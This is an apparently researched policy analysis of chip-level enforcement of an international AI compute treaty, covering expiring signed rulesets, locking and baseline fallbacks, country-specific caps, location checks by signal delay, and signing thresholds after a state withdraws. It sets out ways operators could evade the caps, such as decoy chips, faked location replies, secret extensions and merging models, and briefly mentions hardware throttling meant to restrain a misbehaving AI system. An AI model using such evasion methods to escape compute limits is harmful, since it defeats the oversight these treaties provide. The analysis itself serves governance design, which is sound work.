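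The other permitted use is a specific workload that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation. The chip would allow it permanently, even in a large cluster. A hospital in E that used an approved model to read scans would notice no change on day 90. It could not switch to a better model later unless the authorities had approved that one too.

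Someone has to decide which workloads qualify. If E could approve its own workloads, it could use this to get around the cap. Petrie and colleagues also warn that nobody can revoke an approval, even though a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

### A guaranteed minimum that nobody can repair

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. A majority of approvers could tighten the normal ruleset as much as they liked but could not take away the computing that the baseline guarantees. If the baseline covered most uses other than research and development, expiry would no longer be an emergency. States might then accept being outvoted, and the treaty might not need lifetime extensions. Petrie and colleagues even imagine that most chips serving users would run on the baseline permanently, and owners would apply for a license only to develop new models.

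The drawback of this guarantee is that a flaw in the baseline can last as long as the chip, whereas a flaw in version 1 disappears when version 1 expires, provided that the next version fixes it. Suppose the baseline miscounts the data leaving a cluster and E's engineers discover this after day 90. A to D could publish a correction, but E would have a strong incentive not to install it, and its chips would never need another file. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any fallback that the approvers cannot revoke.

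The chosen limits would also become too loose as better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect any fixed threshold to become outdated soon. If the computing needed halved every year, a 16-chip cluster could do after five years what took 512 chips at the start. The approvers could lower the cap in the normal ruleset to compensate, but they could not shrink a guaranteed baseline, which is a reason to start with a very small one and enlarge it later. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early devices in any case and might have to come in a later generation.

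A baseline could also slow the chips down instead of restricting what they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a licensing scheme from RAND, a US research organization, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Slowing every chip by the same factor does little against a state with a large fleet. At 1% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could match the output of 1,000 at full speed and reach 10^25 operations in about four months.

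More selective slowing may be possible. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one memory cache to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a language model reads its input by up to 80%, with almost no effect on the stage in which it writes its answer. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly instead slowed the writing stage and had almost no effect on reading. The controls need very little extra circuitry. Ma and Forzani designed them to restrain a misbehaving AI system and tested only the running of finished models, so it is unclear how much they would slow training. Even if training also slowed by 80%, 100,000 H100s could still pass 10^25 operations in six days, so a treaty that relied on slowing would also need to limit cluster size.

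### Staying on version 1

E's chips can keep the cap of 10^26 after day 90 if E and two other states sign an extension. The extension works only on devices that still run version 1, so it would not help an operator in A who had installed version 2 and regretted it.

The number of signatures required to extend version 1 determines who has leverage. If one were enough, no state could stop another's chips by refusing to sign, but any approver could put off new rules indefinitely by extending the old ones. If all five had to sign, any one of them could let version 1 expire. If three must sign, blocking an extension takes three refusals, so one government can't do it alone.

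A majority is less reassuring in a small group. With three approvers, any two form a majority and could refuse extensions until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some states might welcome this leverage if they could use it to obtain stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

A low threshold also makes secret extensions easier. Attestation would expose one on any device the other states could query, but a government could hide chips in a secret facility and claim they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting files. They leave the details to future research.

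Even an open extension leaves two caps in force at once. The states that sign it would probably want something in return, or a deadline for E to choose.

### Following version 2, and the way back

Version 2 needs no further signatures. E's operators can install it before day 90 to avoid an interruption, or afterward to restart locked chips. They could then train models with up to 10^25 operations. E's government might forbid the installation, but companies with idle data centers would press the government to allow it. If the chips lock on expiry, most disputes over an amendment may well end this way.

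Installing version 2 helps E only temporarily, because that version was signed on day 60 and expires on day 150. E then needs whatever rules the other states have signed next. If E has left the treaty, it would be following rules made by governments that no longer have to give it a say.

It is also hard to reverse. Suppose E's operators install version 2 on day 85, and on day 100 the other states agree that E may return to the old cap. The original version 1 file no longer works, because it has expired and because rollback protection blocks any file numbered below version 2. Rollback protection would also block an extension of version 1.

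Engineers would have to reissue the old rules as version 3. The new number would change the file's hash, so the original signatures would no longer match and four states would have to sign again. They would probably not want an exact copy either. If version 2 had fixed security flaws, version 3 would need the old cap and the new fixes, and someone would have to test the combination.

The four states would then have signed a file that loosens the cap on every device in the world. Operators in A could install version 3 as easily as operators in E. To prevent this, the file would have to work only on E's devices, which would mean separate versions by country.

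A treaty could make the return easier by delaying rollback protection. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip compares each firmware file's version number with a stored minimum, and installing new firmware need not raise that minimum at once. If the minimum stayed at 1 until day 90, operators could try version 2 and go back while version 1 was still valid. They could stay on version 1 until then anyway, but the delay would also let an operator prove to other states that it was running version 2, switch back without telling them, and start a larger training run. Frequent attestation would make this riskier for the operator.

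The simplest precaution for a state that may want to opt out is to wait until it has decided before installing the new version. This gives cautious governments a reason to delay every update, including those that only fix bugs.

### Unlocking

If the chips were designed to unlock on expiry, E would be free of the cap on day 90 without asking anyone. This would match its legal position if it had left the treaty by then. But it would also make every rule optional, because an operator in any of the five states could decline version 2, wait for version 1 to expire and then train without a limit. After a deadlock, every chip still on version 1 would unlock on the same day.

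The states could avoid this by signing a release, a new version with no restrictions. It would take four signatures, so E would need to get three from the governments it was leaving. Like the reissued version 1, the release would have to name E's devices, or it would lift the restrictions on everyone else's too. It would also be permanent in practice, because a released chip needs no further files and nobody could bring it back under the rules without its owner's help.

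The table compares the five outcomes for E's chips on day 90. An extension needs three signatures, and a new version needs four.

| Outcome | What triggers it | Signatures | What owners in E can run | Who gains leverage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | No valid file by day 90 | None | Nothing until they load a valid file | States that can refuse an extension | Civilian services stop; an outage or the loss of the keys has the same effect |
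| Baseline ruleset | No valid file by day 90 | None | Small isolated clusters and approved workloads | The other states, but less than with a lock | Nobody can force a repair; small clusters become more capable |
| Version 1 extended | E finds two co-signers | Three | Training up to 10^26 operations | The possible co-signers | Secret extensions; E keeps a looser cap than the others |
| Version 2 | Operators in E install it | Four, already given | Training up to 10^25 operations | A to D | E's government may forbid it; going back takes a new signed version |
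| Unlock | Expiry, if built in, or a signed release | None if built in, four for a release | Anything | E | Others can escape by waiting; a release cannot be undone |

### Rules that can only loosen

These problems all arise because the approvers can force a stricter rule on chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie discuss an alternative they call a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The simplest ratchet has no forced updates. Rulesets never expire, and owners install a new one only if it allows them something extra.

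Under a ratchet, the five states might start with a cap of 10^25 and raise it to 10^26 later. If E rejected the change, its chips would remain under the stricter cap, which would harm nobody else. If E withdrew, its chips would keep the rules they had. E would neither lose nor gain computing, and no other state could use an expiry date to pressure it.

The weakness is that the approvers have to be strict enough at the start, because they could not later lower the cap in response to new evidence, add a new kind of control or make owners repair a flaw. A harmless computation within the original cap could also become dangerous as training methods improved.

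Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about its size. The first ruleset could ban all work above a moderate size, and later versions could add exceptions. At first the restricted chips might go only into data centers that run approved models. Most existing chips would have no such restrictions, so governments would also have to halt frontier research by other means while the new chips spread.

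Owners would still have some reason to update. Chips used for research could be set to share advanced models only with devices that prove they run a recent version of the rules. An owner who stayed on the original rules would keep the computing power but lose access to new models.

### The case for locking and the objections

The main argument for locking is that E would gain no computing by leaving. If its chips stop when it refuses the members' rules, it cannot use them to overtake states that are still keeping to the cap. Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to members of their proposed agreement. Their draft would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Where verification fell short, owners would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. They present the continued use of AI chips as an incentive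 to join, and a lock on expiry would make it an incentive to stay as well.

The most immediate objection is the harm to civilians. Hospitals, banks and public services in E would lose any AI system that ran on the locked chips, although they had no part in the decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cutting the power to a whole data center would also stop important computing unrelated to AI, and proposes housing that computing separately. A lock inside the chip is more precise than cutting the power, since ordinary servers in the same building stay on. Neither separate housing nor a lock inside the chip helps a hospital whose own software needs an AI chip.

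E's government could end the disruption by installing version 2, and supporters of a lock could say the government is responsible if it does not, but that would do little for patients. A baseline with approved workloads would protect them better, as would separate chips for research. Until one of these exists, a lock would put civilian services at risk in every dispute.

Blackmail is a danger mainly when a single state can block renewal. If the treaty let a majority extend the current rules, no single government could blackmail the others. Several governments acting together still could, and this would be easier with licenses for individual devices than with a common ruleset. A baseline would reduce the damage they could threaten.

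States may also refuse to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many to find remote power over their chips unacceptable, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several jurisdictions would share that power. Remote control also meets resistance in the United States. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet by supporters of a US bill on checking the location of exported chips, stresses that the bill forbids kill switches and quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." This objection is to switches that one government or company might control. A lock that needs signatures from several states is less open to abuse, but a government that distrusts the other signatories may not see much difference.

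Locking chips permanently may also weaken the protection against tampering. Opening a working chip's enclosure risks destroying something valuable, but a permanently locked chip is worth little to E, so E's engineers could experiment on thousands of them with little to lose. E would be risking more if the chips could still work in small clusters and run approved models.

Like a full lock, a baseline ruleset would keep E from training frontier models on its treaty chips, and it would do less harm to civilians. But it depends on technology that early devices will probably lack, and it may not persuade the most important states to join. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

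## Running different rule versions in different countries

Suppose the treaty lets E reject the lower cap and remain a member under the original text. E's chips should then keep enforcing version 1 (a cap of 10^26 operations), while chips in A to D enforce version 2 (a cap of 10^25). To keep version 1 running past day 90, E finds two states willing to sign an extension until day 180.

In its simplest form, the extension is a short signed message containing the hash of version 1 and a new expiry date. Every device still on version 1 will accept it, in any country. A company in A with 100,000 chips might have updated 60,000 of them by day 90 and left the other 40,000 on version 1 or in their boxes. The message meant for E lets those 40,000 chips keep the old cap. At the peak speed of an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The run would break A's obligations,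 and honest attestations would reveal it, but the chips would not block it.

Users of Ethereum had a similar problem in 2016. Ethereum is a shared ledger for a currency called ether, maintained by thousands of computers that apply the same rules. That June, someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran as software on the network and diverted about 3.6 million ether. Most participants adopted new rules that moved the money into a refund account. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger and kept the old rules, and their network became Ethereum Classic. EIP-779, Ethereum's technical record of the change, places the split at block 1,920,000. The new rules required the first ten blocks after the split to carry a marker so that software could distinguish the two networks.

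Payments carried no such marker. A payment is a signed message, and both networks had inherited the same accounts and message format. If someone sent ether on one network, the recipient could submit the same signed payment on the other and collect the sender's coins there too. Buterin's proposal EIP-155 (2016) fixed this by including a network number in the data that the sender signs: 1 for Ethereum and 61 for Ethereum Classic. Ethereum adopted the fix four months after the split, and Ethereum Classic followed two months later. Payments in the old format stayed valid, so the fix protected only people whose software used the new one.

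An extension of version 1 needs the same kind of label. The signed message has to name E or list E's devices, and each device has to check whether the message applies to it. Version 1 must include this check from the start, because adding it later would require a new version with four signatures.

An important difference from Ethereum is that E's operators cannot choose their chips' rules, and their version expires unless other states sign. Anyone running an Ethereum computer could choose either set of rules, and both networks could continue without each other's help.

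### Assigning a chip to a country

The manufacturer could set which country's rules a chip follows at the factory, by storing a country code or a separate set of public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. But this records only where the manufacturer expected the chip to go, so a company in A that later bought used chips made for E would get E's looser cap. Aarne and Petrie also recommend giving every customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody who has sabotaged a batch can buy all of it. Separate national stocks would weaken that protection.

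A license tied to a device's identity is easier to change. An extension could list the devices it covers, and with 16-byte identifiers, a list of a million devices would take up only 16 megabytes. Alternatively, it could cover all devices registered in E, with a separate signed register listing them.

Whoever keeps the register could misuse it. Aarne and Petrie mention licenses issued by the government of the country where the device is meant to operate. If A's government alone decided which version its chips needed, it could quietly approve version 1 for a laboratory in A. If E's government controlled its own list, it could add chips located in A. Requiring several states to sign each entry would make both kinds of misuse harder, but those states could then leave a particular data center in E off the list.

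A register also doesn't show where a chip is. Suppose a company in E renews the licenses of 40,000 chips for 90 days and sells the chips to a company in A the next day. The buyer has 89 days under the old cap, enough for three runs of 10^26 operations.

### Checking location by signal delay

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, strong flexHEG devices would make location checks unnecessary, because other states could trust the chips wherever they were. That is true only if the same rules apply everywhere, because if caps differ between countries, a chip's location determines what it may do.

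The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on landmark servers, which are computers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. Light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, so it is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka and cannot be in Shanghai, which is just under 1,400 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai has a delay of 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometers. This limit is much larger than the true distance because internet traffic often takes indirect routes.

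IAPS estimates the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks, achieved a precision of 100 kilometers across a large part of the area tested. Petrie and colleagues expect that checks will usually identify only the country. They also describe a way to protect privacy in which the device measures its own location without identifying itself to the landmark, then reports only that it is in a permitted area.

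Unlike export controls, which require evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden country, E's exemption requires evidence that the chip is inside E. The exemption should apply only if the whole area where the chip might be lies within E's borders. Otherwise, the chip should enforce version 2. An operator in A then gains nothing by slowing the replies, because a longer delay enlarges that area and leaves the chip under version 2's stricter cap.

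Faster replies are a bigger danger, especially near a border. IAPS cites Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 kilometers apart, or half a millisecond by fiber. Renting a private fiber line between them might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which anyone with a large cluster could afford. A chip on one side of the border could then pass for one on the other.

Signals sent by laser through space can also travel about 50% faster than light in fiber. IAPS suggests that, if this became a serious problem, the calculation could use the speed of light in a vacuum. In the Osaka example, that would increase the radius of the circle around the landmark from 933 to about 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai. The Tokyo chip would then need a closer landmark to prove that it was outside China.

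E's exemption would therefore need landmarks inside E, where E's government could seize them. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that landmarks could be flexHEG devices, and that chips could accept landmarks run by several states. For US export controls, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A treaty would need an operator that both E and the other four countries trusted.

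The check also works only if the right chip is answering. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the identity key from a current Nvidia chip. An operator could then leave a decoy in E to answer the landmarks while the real chip ran in A. A flexHEG enclosure should make the key harder to steal.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They ran a test program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, ten times with each of two inputs, and compared the results with earlier measurements. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs did so every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. The method would need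 very consistent timing before it could be used to check location.

Signal checks cannot find chips that are switched off, in transit or cut off from the internet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests random recalls, in which an inspector names a few serial numbers and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby office. Under the treaty, E's operators could send the recalled chips to an inspection post in E. Inspectors would have to watch for substitutes. In a 2026 US case, prosecutors allege that smugglers put genuine serial-number labels on dummy servers.

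The technology is at an early stage. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips and say that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a US bill on exported chips, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

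Even if the bill passes, it will not require chips to switch rules at a border. Its text, as quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, says that it must not be read as requiring a "geofencing mechanism". Changing a chip's cap based on where the chip is would be a form of geofencing.

### Three ways to write two caps

Even if every chip could identify its country, the states would still have to decide how to write national differences into the rules. The table shows three designs.

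| Design | What the chips run | Who signs | How E could change its own cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruleset with national settings | The same file everywhere, with a table that has a row for each state | Four of the five states for the file, three for a row | Get two other states to sign a new row |
| Separate branches | Version 1 and its successors in E, version 2 and its successors elsewhere | E, perhaps with partners, for its branch; A to D for theirs | Sign a new version of its branch |
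| Common minimum with national additions | A shared cap of 10^26, with an added cap of 10^25 in A to D | Four of the five states for the shared part, each state for its own addition | Tighten it alone; loosening it takes four signatures |

The table of national settings builds on a suggestion by Petrie and Aarne that a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. E's exemption would be a single entry. If E later accepted the lower cap and then regretted it, the states could change the entry back without reissuing an old version under a new number. But three states could lower E's cap against its will. The treaty could prevent this by requiring E's signature for any reduction in its row and four signatures for any increase.

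Wi-Fi equipment already uses a table of this kind. Governments permit different radio channels and power levels, and a laptop has to follow local rules. Linux, an open-source operating system, keeps the rules for every country in a single database, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux wireless regulatory documentation*. The database's maintainer signs the compiled file with a private key, according to the notes in its code repository, *wireless-regdb.git*. One country's entry can change without affecting the rest. On November 7, 2014, for example, the maintainer added wider channels for Algeria, Dominica, Malaysia, Panama and Venezuela. Updates continue, and ManKier's *Package wireless-regdb* lists a version from March 2026.

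When Linux cannot determine which country it is in, it applies a restrictive "world" setting. On most 5-gigahertz channels, the device can then listen but cannot start a transmission. If a device's driver has its own list of permitted channels, the shared database cannot add to it. The developers explain in *Implementation review* that drivers and hardware may have their own restrictions and that the database is a safety net. AI chips could likewise enforce the lower cap until they proved they were in E.

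The comparison with Wi-Fi fails on enforcement. The Linux package includes a command for setting the country, and nobody checks whether the owner sets the right one. A wrong setting does limited harm because radio interference fades with distance, whereas a model trained under the wrong cap can be copied anywhere. The political stakes are also lower for Wi-Fi. One maintainer signs the whole database and describes it as a "good faith attempt" to record national rules, but rival governments would have to negotiate each row of a treaty table.

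Separate branches would create a rule fork, a lasting split between rulesets that different parties maintain. If E could sign its branch alone, it could raise its cap to 10^27 or remove it, and the other states would have little reason to regard E as a member. If E needed co-signers from states A to D, those states would have to approve code that their own chips did not use. Separate branches therefore suit a state that has left better than one that rejects a single rule.

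With a common minimum, E needs no exemption, because only A to D add to it. One government's signature is enough to tighten the rules safely. But if A can add the lower cap alone, it can presumably also remove it alone, and B, C and D would then lose the assurance that made them accept the cap. To prevent this, the states would have to agree that A could remove the cap only with, say, three of the group's four signatures.

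The table is the simplest solution for a dispute over one number. It keeps all chips on the same code and lets the states end the exemption without replacing anything else.

### How the looser cap leaks

None of these designs keeps the effects of E's cap inside E. A company in A that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations cannot do so at home, but it can rent 50,000 H100s in E, which correctly enforce E's cap, and finish in about 12 days at peak speed.

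A location check cannot prevent this. Petrie and colleagues point out that flexHEG devices cannot verify who benefits from a computation. A could forbid its companies to rent foreign chips for runs above 10^25, and cloud companies in E could check their customers' identities and report large runs. Both measures depend on E's cooperation or on A finding out by other means, and E's cloud companies would profit from renting out the chips.

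A cluster that spans both countries is harder to judge. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations behind the data it handles. If a joint run reaches 10^25 operations, chips in A stop, but chips in E can continue to 10^26. A's chips will then have contributed to a model trained with up to ten times as many operations as A's cap allows.

The contribution could be much larger. A company could train ten separate models in A, each with just under 10^25 operations, and send them to E to be combined into one. The log in E would record a combined total just under 10^26, which is legal there, though A's chips would have supplied nearly all the computing. Combining models this way usually works less well than one large run. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that combining or refining models outside the system would help a developer more than ten times as much computing would,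 but the two caps differ by only a factor of ten.

One remedy is to let the stricter rule govern any mixed run. Each chip would add its cap to the log, and the lowest cap in the log would apply to the whole run. A run with any contribution from A would stop at 10^25, even if it continued in E. The rule needs an exception for small contributions. Otherwise, a chip in A that only sorted some training data could impose A's cap on a whole data center in E.

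However, E's chips will not follow this rule if version 1 was written before anyone thought of it. E could refuse a revised version, and an extension leaves the code unchanged. The chips in A to D therefore have to enforce the rule by not exchanging training data or models with any device that cannot attest to the required version. They can do this by encrypting each model so that only an approved recipient can decrypt it.

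This works for clusters as long as the devices are secure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could pass the combined results of one cluster's training steps to another. They also note that developers are interested in training across several distant sites, which would make international clusters more common. A refusal to connect would then hinder ordinary companies more, since a firm with data centers in both A and E could not use them together even for a run well below both caps. The chips could allow such runs if E's devices attested that they would stop at 10^25, but that again requires new code in E.

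Refusing to share models is less effective as pressure on E. Under the lower cap, developers in A to D can use at most 10^25 operations to train a model, while those in E can use ten times as many. Losing access to models from A to D would therefore matter to E mainly if their developers had better methods or data. The refusal also wouldn't stop E from using models that are published openly.

A developer in E might also train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and send it to A. If the model arrives with its log, chips in A can block further training. Whether they should also block running the model is a separate decision. A general ban on running models trained with more than 10^25 operations would also cover those that companies in A had lawfully trained before version 2, so the rule would need an exception for older models.

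If the developer removes the log, the model looks like ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose a three-month delay for such data, which slows someone who has to restart a run ten times, but here the developer has already finished the larger run and has to wait only once. A's chips would have to require a signed log or an auditor's explanation for anything that looks like a trained model, however long the data had been delayed.

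Even then, people in A could use the model over the internet while it ran in E. Only their questions and its answers would cross the border, and no chip in A would run the model. People in A could also train a smaller model on the more capable model's answers. Chip rules can keep the larger models off hardware in A to D, but keeping out their effects would require controls on internet services, which no version of the ruleset could provide.

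### Fixing bugs after the split

Suppose on day 100, engineers discover that the log loses some entries when a chip restarts, so a developer could exceed either cap. A to D fix the error in version 3. E's chips are on an extended version 1, so they keep the flaw as well as the rules for the length of the extension.

E could install version 3, but that file also contains the lower cap. If fixes and rule changes come in the same file, E cannot accept the fix without the rule change. The alternative is a corrected version 1, which someone has to write, test and get four states to sign. E's engineers could write it, but at least three of the other four governments would have to review and approve a file that none of their own chips needed.

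Their willingness would depend on the flaw. A to D would want to correct an error that let E exceed its cap, but E might not. If the flaw let thieves steal models from data centers in E, E would want the fix urgently, and the others could demand concessions in return. They would also have made the danger worse by publishing version 3, because the flexHEG design is open source and anyone could compare the two versions to find the flaw that remained in E.

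Separate branches also need separate version counters. With one counter for all devices, a chip that installed a corrected file for E numbered 4 could never install version 3, even if E later accepted the lower cap. The counters also have to be secure. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the rollback protection on H100s is probably not secure enough for this kind of use.

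The states can avoid much of this by putting the code and the national settings in separate signed files. E would then install the same corrected code as everyone else and keep its setting of 10^26. This works for a cap, which is only a number, but less well if the disputed amendment adds something new, such as a mandatory safety test during training, because the test is itself code. Engineers could include the test in everyone's code and switch it off in E, but E would have to trust that nobody could switch it on without its consent.

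Each such option also has to work with all the others. If states could reject five such amendments independently, there could be 32 combinations to test, and an error in one combination might appear in only one country. A treaty could limit the number by giving each opt-out an end date. For example, the other states might promise to maintain E's settings and sign its fixes for two years. E would then have to accept the lower cap, negotiate a new exemption or leave.

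## Who can sign new rules after a state leaves

If E cannot get an exemption from the lower cap, it may withdraw. Every device in the world would still list E's public key beside those of A, B, C and D, and would still require four valid signatures on a new version and three on an extension. Devices could not detect from the signature check that E had left the treaty.

If E stops signing, the other four can change the rules only when they all agree. Any one of them can then block a new version, which used to take two refusals. Extensions also become harder to pass, because blocking one takes two members instead of three.

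E might also keep signing new rules after it leaves. If A, B and C want a change that D opposes, E can supply the fourth signature, and a government that has left the treaty would then decide which rules bind its members. E could ask for something in return, such as a release for its own chips, and A, B, C and E together have the four signatures needed to approve that too.

### The arithmetic of blocking

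Let n be the number of votes and k the number of signatures a change needs. If b votes are withheld, the change fails when the remaining n − b are fewer than k. The smallest blocking group therefore has n − k + 1 votes. In the example, two votes are enough to block a new version.

A state that leaves and never signs counts as a permanent refusal, so after each such departure it takes one fewer member to block a change. The table assumes that departed states sign nothing.

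| Situation | New version needs | Members who can block it | Extension needs | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 4 of 5 members | 2 | 3 of 5 members | 3 |
| E has left, key still listed | All 4 members | 1 | 3 of 4 members | 2 |
| E's key removed, thresholds unchanged | All 4 members | 1 | 3 of 4 members | 2 |
| E's key removed, both thresholds set to 3 | 3 of 4 members | 2 | 3 of 4 members | 2 |
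| D and E have left, keys still listed | Impossible | Not applicable | All 3 members | 1 |

In the last case, A, B and C could keep the current rules in force indefinitely but could never change them, even to fix a bug. If one of the three then left or refused to sign, the rules would expire everywhere.

If every approver must sign each new version, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, a single departure prevents any further changes to the rules. The remaining states cannot even remove the departed state's key, because that requires a new version. The same can happen if some states have several votes, an option Aarne and Petrie consider, because a state with enough votes to veto new versions would keep that veto after leaving.

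### Removing E's key

The remaining states can solve this with a firmware update that changes the list of signers, which Petrie and Aarne allow for in their design. The update contains a table with four public keys instead of five, and the new thresholds. Each device checks the update under the old rule, which requires signatures from four of the five original signers. E has little reason to help, so A, B, C and D must all sign. Once a device has installed the update, it applies the new table to everything it checks afterwards.

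Ordinary software has a similar procedure. Under The Update Framework, a published specification for securing software updates, devices ship with trusted root keys. If attackers steal fewer of these keys than the signing threshold, the software's maintainers revoke the stolen keys in a normal rotation. A proposed extension, *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, describes a file that lists the new keys and the new threshold and is signed by a threshold of the old keys. If attackers hold a full threshold, the specification calls for replacing the root keys outside the update system. The five states would also have to do this if too few willing signers remained, which for sealed chips might mean taking each one to a trusted workshop.

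Because the others need D's signature, D can set conditions, most obviously on the new threshold. If the threshold stays at four, D keeps its veto, but the remaining states couldn't change the rules if another state left. A threshold of three restores the old balance, in which it takes two members to block a change. A threshold of two would be too low, because A and B could sign one version of the rules while C and D signed a conflicting one, and devices would accept either.

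The states also have to decide when to remove E's key. During a notice period E is still a member with a vote, so removing its key early would amount to expelling it. A to D could remove it at any time, with the same four signatures they need for a new cap. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a state's own signature before its key is removed, but then a state that had left could keep its key on every device forever by refusing to sign.

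Chips that have been in storage since before the withdrawal hold only the old table. They will reject a version with three signatures until someone loads the removal file. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), a software-update system, solves this problem with a chain of signed links. A device that is years out of date can start from the keys it already has and verify each later set in turn.

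### What E can do with its own chips

E can order its operators not to install the removal file. This helps E somewhat, because under the old table its chips accept an extension signed by E and any two other states. Under the new table, they would need signatures from three of A, B, C and D.

But keeping the old table does not give E any more signatures. Its ruleset still expires after 90 days, and any license its chips need still runs out. E's chips would accept a later version signed by three members if E added its own signature as the fourth. However, that version also contains the new table, so installing it would delete E's key.

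If E's chips hold only the five shared keys, E cannot write its own rules for them either. Issuing a new version or adding a key takes four signatures, and E can supply only one. E could write its own rules only if the designers had given devices meant for E an extra public key, called a national key, and a rule that a single signature from its holder is enough.

An unrestricted national key would let E replace the rules on the day it left. It would also let E replace them while it was still a member, and the other members would find out only through attestation, so for E the agreement would work like a verification-based one. Anyone who stole that single private key could also remove the restrictions on every chip in the country.

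The designers could instead make the national key work only after a delay. E would load a signed withdrawal notice onto its devices, and the key would become active once the protected clock had counted six months. To stop E from starting the countdown in secret, the devices would have to require proof that the notice was public, such as a second signature from whoever keeps the treaty's records.

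A narrower key could sign only extensions of the version in force when E left. E's chips would then keep working under their existing cap without anyone's help, but E could not loosen the cap. E also could not fix a bug in that version without three other signatures.

All of these keys have a weakness for E, because A to D can delete them in the next update if they are stored in ordinary firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a firm commitment about future updates requires a part of the device that no update can modify. A permanent national key would be safe from the other states, but nobody could revoke it if it were stolen. Other major powers would probably demand one too, and if every state had an unrestricted key, the chips would no longer enforce the treaty against any of them.

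### Refusing to sign after escaping the rules

The power to withhold a signature is most dangerous when a state no longer needs signatures itself. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that can bypass the guarantee processors on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything as the current version nears its expiry date, so that its rivals' chips lock while its own keep running. If the deadlock lasted 60 days, 100,000 H100s freed this way could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, five times the version 1 cap.

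One state can do this alone if every approver must sign and no extension is possible. If a new version needs four signatures and an extension needs three, the state needs one accomplice to block a new version and two to block an extension. If E has left but its key is still listed, two members who had escaped the rules could block every extension, because E's missing signature would count as the third refusal. This is a strong reason to remove the key quickly.

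### Rules aimed at one state

Lower thresholds reduce the danger of a hold-up but make it easier for a majority to act against one member. Besides slowing a rival's chips, the majority might try to force a leading AI developer to share its technology, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

A veto is the surest protection. Aarne and Petrie also consider building limits on future rules into the ruleset, but they doubt that engineers could write a principle such as "do not disadvantage a particular state" in code. But they also note that the power to overrule one state can prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that governments might accept it if none of them could tell in advance which state would be the target.

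Some discriminatory rules might be hidden in the firmware rather than openly adopted. Nikitin and colleagues have independent servers rebuild each release from its source code and compare the result with the file that users will install. Governments could do the same before signing to check that the file matches the published code. This would not help E against a rule that the other four had openly agreed on. Once E has left, it can only refuse to install such a rule and accept that its chips will expire.

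### Signing two versions at once

An approver can also cheat by providing extra signatures. For example, A could publicly sign version 2 and secretly sign an extension of version 1 for its own data centers. With signature thresholds of four and three, A needs at least one accomplice who also signs both.

If a new version needs k signatures and an extension needs m, at least k + m − n of the n signers must have signed both. In the example, an extension threshold of one makes that number zero, so E could extend version 1 alone after leaving and offer the extension to companies in any country. With a threshold of four, at least three states would have to sign both files, but two members could block any extension, and after E left, one member could.

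Attestation provides a second check, but not on chips that a government claims to have lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licenses to those chips, which would restore some confidence if the loss was genuine. Attestation also fails if someone extracts a device's identity key, the risk that Tee and Happel describe.

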